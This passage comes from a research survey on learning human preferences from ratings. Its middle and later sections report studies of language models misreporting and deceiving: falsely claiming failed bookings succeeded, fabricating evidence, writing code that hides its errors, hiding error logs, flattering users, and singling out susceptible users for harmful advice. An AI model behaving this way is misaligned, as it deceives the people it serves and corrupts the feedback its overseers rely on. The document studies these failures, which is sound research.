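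The 82% limit assumes that every pair is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the limit can be lower even with the same agreement. Suppose 40% of pairs have an obvious winner and 60% are toss-ups. Two people would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 70%. But the best possible description would also match only 70% of labels, since it could only guess on the toss-ups. Researchers would need several judgments of each pair to tell these cases apart.

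The limit also depends on why people agree or disagree. If both people are misled by the same fluent but false answers, the best predictor will reproduce their mistake. If they want different things, separate descriptions of each person could do better than 82%.

Ties complicate the calculation further. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained experts and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and picked opposite winners in only 4.5% of cases. They could also call a tie, so the formula for a forced choice would be misleading there.

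*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) uses human agreement as the upper limit for an LLM judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.48, while pairs of experts averaged 0.724. The paper reports this as 67% of human agreement. That percentage is probably too high, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's, so the highest possible agreement with it should be above 0.724.

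Noise in human ratings can't always explain why an LLM judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of AI responses had an average correlation of 0.967, so noise could explain little of any large disagreement with an LLM.

### Whether people repeat their own judgments

The most direct way to measure an evaluator's noise is to ask her the same question twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a random order.

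On average, people changed their answers to a repeated choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so most often when it involved many trade-offs. A description that always predicted a person's usual answer would therefore be right only about 80% to 94% of the time on these choices. Models fitted to individuals also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and inferred weights both changed a lot than for people who were stable in both.

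Not all of the change looked random. People with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that came from people working out what they cared about, so this is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a real dataset.

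The same people's stated reasons differed most from their inferred weights, apparently because they used few features but said that more mattered. That difference was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of scoring them.

Small changes between a first and second rating are normal even in simpler tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who re-rated the similarity of two responses gave the same score out of 5 in 16 of 24 cases and never changed a score by more than one point.

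Feedback on AI responses shows much larger changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to identical text. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference but had to enter a score, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Because the cases were selected for having different scores, they don't show how often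 people rate identical text inconsistently.

The classification relies on what the text was about, not on evidence of what participants were thinking. Some of the changes may have a simpler cause, because PRISM participants rated the opening responses from several models together. A participant whose taste never changed could have given a greeting 10 beside better replies and 100 beside worse ones.

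Wording also affects ratings. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Dropping the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, mostly because consistent raters scored prompts as more harmful. This isn't obviously an improvement, because the filter may favor strict raters over careful ones. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

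Researchers can also exclude uncertain choices instead of excluding evaluators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices between responses after three days. They were so inconsistent about responses they had called "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. This makes the test more reliable, but the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of how well the models predict close choices.

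Repeatable judgments can still mislead. One evaluator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean supportive. Both will be consistent, but they are answering different questions. An evaluator may also change her mind after acting on an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that immediate judgments rely on noticeable qualities such as fluency, while later ones can take results into account. The owner of the stained shirt might give the same advice the same rating on Monday and Tuesday, then revise it on Wednesday after washing the shirt.

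### When language models do every job

Many studies use one LLM to simulate the evaluator, another to name the aspects and a third to grade the result. If all three judge clarity in the same way, their outputs can agree and still be wrong about what people value. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, because Wedgwood and colleagues found that LLMs agreed with one another more often than with people.

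Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found that LLMs can be far wrong about what people like. They collected 1.17 million answers from the three sites and ranked each by its votes against other answers to the same question. They then had four families of LLMs write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. The LLMs put more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning into the answers meant to be popular. On the sites, popular answers tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, while answers with explicit reasoning tended to be slightly less popular.

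A model trained to predict popularity from the LLMs' answers failed to predict real votes (correlations between −0.10 and −0.04). A method tested on readers simulated by these LLMs might therefore do very well but fail on real readers. The votes aren't a pure measure of quality, since people also vote for answers that entertain them. This study also used an LLM to score the answers' qualities, but Zhang, Xiang and colleagues checked its scores against people's on a sample of 100 questions and found correlations of 0.87 or higher. Other studies could run the same check.

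Researchers can also estimate which features separate an LLM's judgments from people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose the model

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature such as length or sentiment, and each γ is how much that feature changes the judge's score beyond its effect on people. The method works out the judge's scores from the probabilities the judge gives each verdict, then uses human labels to estimate β and the γs.

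Suppose β is 1 and γ for length is 0.5 per 100 words. If people like the two answers about the wine stain equally, the judge scores the 150-word answer 0.5 points higher and picks it 62% of the time. If γ were zero, the judge might still favor length, but only as much as people do. Removing all of a judge's preference for length could therefore move its ratings further from those of people who share that preference. Maia Polo and colleagues found that correcting six LLM judges for γ brought them closer to human ratings. However, the model gives each response a single human score, so it can't represent people who want different things.

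LLM judges can do well when the standard is explicit. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 choices about which response better suited a user with a given profile. An LLM judge given the same profiles matched the majority in 90% of cases. This suggests that the judge can apply a description much as people do, but someone would still have to ask the user whether the description is right.

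### Inferred thinking traces

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, use LLMs to infer the reasons behind ratings that people gave without explanation, such as scores from 1 to 5 for a short story's complexity. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, rates the same story several times. The method keeps the first attempt whose score matches the person's, as a guess at that person's "thinking trace".

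Zhang, Gao and colleagues used these traces to train other LLMs as raters and to write clearer rating instructions. Both made LLM ratings agree more with human ratings, and the new instructions also made different LLMs' ratings agree more with one another.

Better predictions don't show that the traces are the evaluators' own reasons. The filter checks the final score but not the reasoning that led to it. A model that wrote irrelevant reasoning and scored at random would match a person's score one time in five. With ten attempts, it would match at least once 89% of the time. Zhang, Gao and colleagues claim only that a matching trace is more likely to resemble the person's thinking, and they leave the validity of the traces outside the scope of their paper.

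The traces could improve predictions in other ways, for example by teaching a rater to apply a vague scale consistently. In one example, the model gave a story 2 out of 5 for engagement because its scenes changed jarringly and its ending was abrupt. The person who gave the same score may have noticed those faults, or may have been bored by the first paragraph and skimmed the rest.

Researchers could test this trace by editing the story. If the jarring changes of scene caused the low score, smoothing them should raise the score among similar readers, and raise it more than equally large edits elsewhere. Researchers could also train a rater on traces that reach the right scores for reasons people reject. If that rater agreed with people as well as one trained on the original traces, the original traces must have helped for some reason other than capturing how people think.

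## How a system can change the ratings it receives

Ratings depend on the evaluator as well as the response, so a system can raise them by influencing the evaluator instead of improving the response. This is called feedback gaming. Suppose a chatbot tells the owner of the wine-stained shirt to use hot water. It could earn a higher rating by correcting the advice to cold water, but also by claiming that textile experts recommend hot water or by complimenting her on how well she looks after her clothes. A developer who sees only the higher rating can't tell which of these happened.

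### Gaming, improvement and persuasion

Every useful response affects its reader somehow, so an effect on the evaluator isn't enough to show that a response gamed its rating. A better test is whether she would stand by the higher rating if she knew the relevant facts and how the response had raised it.

Nobody can tell from a chatbot's sympathetic words alone whether they improve its answer or game its rating. Suppose someone writes that she has lost her job, and the chatbot sympathizes before explaining how to claim unemployment benefits. The sympathy raises her rating by changing her mood, but comfort was probably part of what she wanted, and she would still approve if she knew it had raised her rating. If she had asked whether losing the job was her own fault, the same sympathy might stop her from noticing that the chatbot never answered.

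Honest persuasion gives the evaluator true and relevant reasons, and she rates the response higher because they convince her. It is harder to say whether persuasion is honest when a response makes only true statements but chooses them selectively. A chatbot might recommend a diet and cite three studies that support it but omit two that don't. Each cited study is a real reason to believe the advice, yet the evaluator might lower her rating if she learned about the other two. No answer can include everything, so an omission matters if the missing evidence would have changed her mind.

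*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. By this definition, a chatbot can change what someone does, or make a decision for her at her request, without disempowering her.

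### Why training rewards influence

A system doesn't need any intention to influence people. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, whatever earned them the rating.

Retraining a chatbot on user ratings can make a rare false response common if users rate it higher than the honest one. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails. In 99% of such cases it reports the failure, and in 1% it happens to write that the booking succeeded. Users can't see what went wrong, so they give a thumbs up to 20% of the honest reports and 80% of the false ones. If the developer retrains the chatbot to imitate the responses that got a thumbs up, each round multiplies the odds of a false report by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99 after one round and to 256:99 after four, when 72% of the reports are false.

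Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the root cause is imperfect feedback rather than any particular algorithm. They got similar results with two training methods, though their experiments with the second were preliminary.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the true quality of a response, the rating a person gives it in limited time, and a reward model's imitation of that rating. Training against a reward model optimizes for the imitation. If a response exploits a flaw that only the reward model has, people can still see that the response is bad and reject it. Gaming human feedback requires a flaw that people share, and such flaws are likely because the reward model learned from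 people's judgments.

A system can raise its ratings without improving its responses by changing what evaluators believe about a response, by changing how they feel or what they want, or by treating susceptible evaluators differently from everyone else. In experiments, real people sometimes approved of wrong answers and flattery. The evidence that systems learn to single out susceptible people comes from simulations.

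### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a language model better at convincing people of wrong answers. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. They trained another small model to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

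For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

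| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the outputs were barely more correct, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They didn't seem to try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

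The trained question-answering model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, its program passed every test evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its errors were easier to find.

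When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how realistic those rewards were. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model had received only the beginning of each text. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had received none of the text. The trained model could therefore still learn to sound correct, though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna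 and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions it.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When they removed the text again but kept Llama 3.1, they still found no reward hacking, which suggests that the change of model or the smaller changes also mattered. They also counted reward hacking only if accuracy fell as the reward rose, which excludes a model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its reward rises. Such a model might be learning only to sound right, which is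 close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the training with the other reward model or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Real evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the models were small and are now old. The programming experiment is also weak evidence about what RLHF does when a developer gives the models the information they need.

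### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A response can also earn approval by making the evaluator feel good. Sycophantic responses do this through flattery, validation or excessive agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement with a user's claims from what they call social sycophancy, which affirms the user herself. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts her claim but may still tell her what she wants to hear.

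In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

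The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

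OpenAI's user tests of this kind measure thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences, and usage. The update therefore did well partly on the same sort of feedback that OpenAI had just trained it to increase, so the test wasn't an independent check on the training.

The episode shows that users of a real product can approve of a version that its developer soon judges unsafe to keep. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

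### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments can separate the effect of sycophancy from the other changes in an update. Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments, with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm what they had done or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right afterwards and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that these participants rated its responses about 9% higher in quality.

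The researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some of these people may have been in the right. The other two experiments address this problem by using situations from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read a single reply. Those who read an affirming reply felt more in the right, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other, and still rated the reply higher. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right they felt.

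These experiments compare affirmation with its absence, so they can't show whether people reward flattery or punish disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help answer this by including an ordinary chatbot. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no particular instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

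People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions detectably higher than the ordinary one. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage objectivity without clearly encouraging more flattery than the ordinary model produced. The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

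The "accuracy" in the paper's title comes from a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers to factual questions. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The people in the study discussed questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. Their ratings therefore show that they disliked an assistant that is more reliable on factual questions, but don't show that they disliked accurate answers. The more popular versions did not produce detectably better or worse emails.

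People may also have good reasons to choose a sycophantic chatbot. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked to pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The choice makes sense for someone who wants to feel understood, but a developer would be mistaken to treat it as a judgment of the advice.

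People can recognize strong sycophancy when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than other chatbots by more than twice the typical spread of the ratings. Users who give a thumbs up aren't asked about sycophancy, so their rating can't show whether they noticed the flattery and liked it or didn't notice it.

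*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time, based on an LLM's ratings of conversations with a range of models. Newer models should flatter more if user approval alone determined how developers trained them, but developers also train against sycophancy, as OpenAI said it would after withdrawing the update. An incentive to train models to flatter may therefore exist without being the main influence on how they respond.

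### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of the same incentive in ordinary use of Claude. They had an LLM classify conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning a risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that people are persecuting her, declare her partner "toxic", or write every message she sends to someone she is dating. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk was that of distorting beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

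The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their actions or value judgments had become distorted. For example, some users who sent messages that Claude had written came back and wrote "it wasn't me". Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a user who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know that something went wrong. But the low ratings for distorted actions are partly a product of the method, because the classifier often relied on expressions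 of regret to detect those actions.

These data come from real users, but they don't show that the disempowering content caused people's approval. Few users rate anything, and those who ask for a complete script may just be pleased to get one. The researchers couldn't compare each response with a less disempowering answer to the same message, as they could in an experiment.

They also tested whether this kind of approval affects training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses then picked the best from samples of different sizes. Larger samples give the reward model's preferences more influence over which response is picked, but they didn't substantially change the share of disempowering picks, at least on these artificial prompts.

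### Singling out susceptible users

If only some people reward a harmful response, a system can get the highest ratings by giving it only to them. Suppose 98% of users approve of a careful answer and the other 2% approve only of one that encourages a harmful plan. Giving everyone careful answers would get 98% approval, but a system that could tell the two groups apart and give each the answer it approves of would get 100%. The gain is only two points, but training still rewards it because the system loses no approval from the other users.

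Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already given it safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. At first, harmful behavior could improve the ratings from every simulated user.

| Setting | What improved the feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
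| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, which fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement with her views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

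The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2, a different family of models, including a version with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, the model learned to encourage it in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by their background information, which described some users as easily convinced and others as independent, though the targeting didn't depend on that exact description.

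Such behavior is hard to find by checking how a model acts on average. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly selected conversations would expect to see two with susceptible users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original model.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely stated openly harmful motives. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answers, so these statements may not be evidence of intent. They had trained the model without any written reasoning, so the harmful behavior didn't depend on writing out a plan first.

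### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. They first added conventional safety data, including HH-RLHF, to the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

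They also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel given the weather. The filter was poor at recognizing this subtler behavior. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model consistently harmful.

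### What the simulations leave open

The main objection is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful behavior. The experiments show what training can do when such users exist, but not how many there are or how consistently they would reward it. Williams and colleagues call their setting about trying harmful things unrealistic because it assumes that users who take the harmful action have a good experience. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give feedback like this. Such a minority seems plausible, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated even undeserved affirmation highly, but approving of a flattering reply is much milder than rewarding encouragement to use drugs.

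Real training also differs from these simulations. Developers combine user feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did, and a real user's messages may give weaker clues to her susceptibility than a written description of her character. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations could collect many such clues. Paid annotators are harder to target because the system usually has no information about them, except when they talk to it themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF.

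In the closest evidence from real use, Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users showed signs of vulnerability, dependence or emotional attachment. This doesn't show that Claude learned to treat these users differently to get better ratings, because people in a crisis ask different questions, and the same way of answering could be riskier for them. To test for targeting, a developer could give a model the same requests with different user histories, before and after training it on user feedback. If the answers to apparently susceptible users became more harmful while the others stayed the same, the training would be the likely cause.

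## Inferring preferences from ratings the system has influenced

Methods for inferring preferences identify what predicts the ratings. If a chatbot has learned to raise its ratings with flattery or made-up evidence, a method that works correctly will show that evaluators reward these tactics. That is true of the ratings, but a developer who takes it as a description of what people want will train the next chatbot to flatter users and make up evidence too.

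### What flattery does to the weights

Suppose a warning about hot water makes an answer 1 point more useful to the owner of the wine-stained shirt. Flattery makes an answer 0.5 points less useful to her because it takes up space that advice could have filled, but she enjoys it enough to rate the answer 0.5 points higher.

| Answer | Usefulness | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, no flattery | 3 | 3 |
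| Warning, no flattery | 4 | 4 |
| No warning, flattery | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Warning, flattery | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A regression on her ratings gives

rating = 3 + 1 × warning + 0.5 × flattery,

while the usefulness of the answers follows

usefulness = 3 + 1 × warning − 0.5 × flattery.

The regression correctly estimates that flattery raises her ratings by 0.5. But if she would want to judge answers by their usefulness once she knew how flattery affected her, her endorsed weight on flattery is −0.5. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. A researcher with a separate measure of usefulness could see the distortion directly, because the evaluator's rating equals usefulness plus 1 point for flattery.

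Now suppose the developer trains on these ratings until every answer flatters. Only the last two rows of the table remain, and the regression gives

rating = 3.5 + 1 × warning.

Flattery no longer varies between responses, so its effect is part of the constant and can't be measured as a preference. Neither Inverse Constitutional AI nor WIMHF could find it, and pairwise choices don't even reveal the constant. An audit would therefore find fewer problems after training than before, even though the answers had become less useful.

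Something similar may be happening to compliments in real chatbots. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same 500 prompts to Claude, GPT and Gemini models released over about a year, and found that the three families had converged on similar levels of complimenting the user. The study doesn't show that human feedback caused the convergence.

In models of individual users, the people whom flattery sways most would get the highest weights on it.

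### Deserved and undeserved agreement

A single weight can also mislead when an aspect is good in some responses and bad in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) show this for agreement with the user in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an LLM to judge whether users' claims were valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

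| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the evaluators' apparent preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. In Chatbot Arena, voters favored agreement even more strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. These margins don't control for length or other aspects of the responses, and the datasets differ in their tasks as well as their evaluators.

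Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for the right reason, but a reward model trained on their ratings may still learn that agreement is good in general. Estimating separate weights for agreement with valid and invalid claims would help, provided someone can tell which claims are valid.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of the reward model to learn them. It notes that a developer who can reliably detect agreement can simply penalize it. But penalizing all agreement would also discourage a chatbot from confirming a user's correct belief that cold water is right for a wine stain. So the harder question, according to the paper, is whether developers can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of training on preferences.

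### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators may reward the wrong behavior simply because they can't see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze an evaluator who sees part of what a system did, forms beliefs about the rest, and chooses between outcomes by their expected value:

judged value = sum of (her probability for each possible course of events) × (its true value to her).

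Ordinary reward modeling learns this judged value, which can differ from the true one.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user reads only a log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −2 if the log shows the error and −4 if it doesn't, because the user can't fix a problem she doesn't know about. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or a skipped installation. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, she judges an empty log to be worth

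0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

She therefore prefers it to a log with an error, and training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. If she put the chance above 50%, her choices would no longer reward hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call such hiding deceptive inflation, meaning that the system earns a better evaluation by making the evaluator overestimate it more.

A suspicious evaluator creates the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and the evaluator takes silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, although she would rather not read one. This is overjustification, in which a system sacrifices too much to correct an underestimate of its work. A regression on her choices would give long logs a positive weight, the opposite of her actual preference.

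Lang and colleagues prove that when the behavior that looks best to the evaluator differs from the best behavior, the system that looks best will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best system. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.

A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could only sometimes infer her true preferences from her choices. In the same example, the log looks the same after a successful installation whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it did, and her choices imply that a report of success is worth 10 to her. Success might be worth 10 with or without the command. But it could also be worth 0 without the command and 100 with it, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. An assistant trained on the second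 set of values would always hide errors, and no number of comparisons could rule those values out.

Under the general theorem, the user's choices reveal her true values (apart from a constant added to all of them) only if every other possible change in the values would alter at least one of her judgments. Lang and colleagues also tested the correction in four simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best behavior. Training that took account of the user's exact beliefs found it in three cases, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

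Real evaluators' beliefs are hard to specify, especially for a long log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling only which relevant features an evaluator believes are present. For a shopping chatbot, this might mean asking whether the evaluator believes the television has 8K resolution, and treating her rating as a response to that belief.

Watching people for longer may not help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose one remedy works 20% of the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes. To her it seems to work 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, so she behaves exactly as an unbiased person would with a remedy that works 60% of the time. A chatbot that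 described half of its failures as successes could have the same effect on her.

Researchers can reveal some biases by intervening. If a researcher arranges for a remedy to fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will eventually give up on it, while someone who dismisses evidence against her beliefs may stick with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify such confirmation bias in an idealized learner, but it can fail when the bias doesn't depend on what the learner already believes. With real users, a developer would need to stage the failures somewhere harmless and get the users' consent.

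### Preferences the system can change

A system may also change the evaluator's preferences, which so far have stayed fixed while something distorted her ratings. For example, her weight on flattery might rise from 0 in January to 0.5 in June because she has come to enjoy it. Pooling her ratings from both months might give a weight of 0.25, which is wrong for both. Estimating each month separately would show the change, but not which month's weight a developer should use.

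In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose evaluation of an action depends on her current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. They compare eight standards for judging the system's behavior.

| Whose judgment counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy |
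| Hers at the end | Any manipulation passes if she ends up approving of it |
| Hers at the start | It can prevent her from changing her mind, or ignore her if she does |
| The one she would have had without the system | It gives no credit for helping her develop better preferences |
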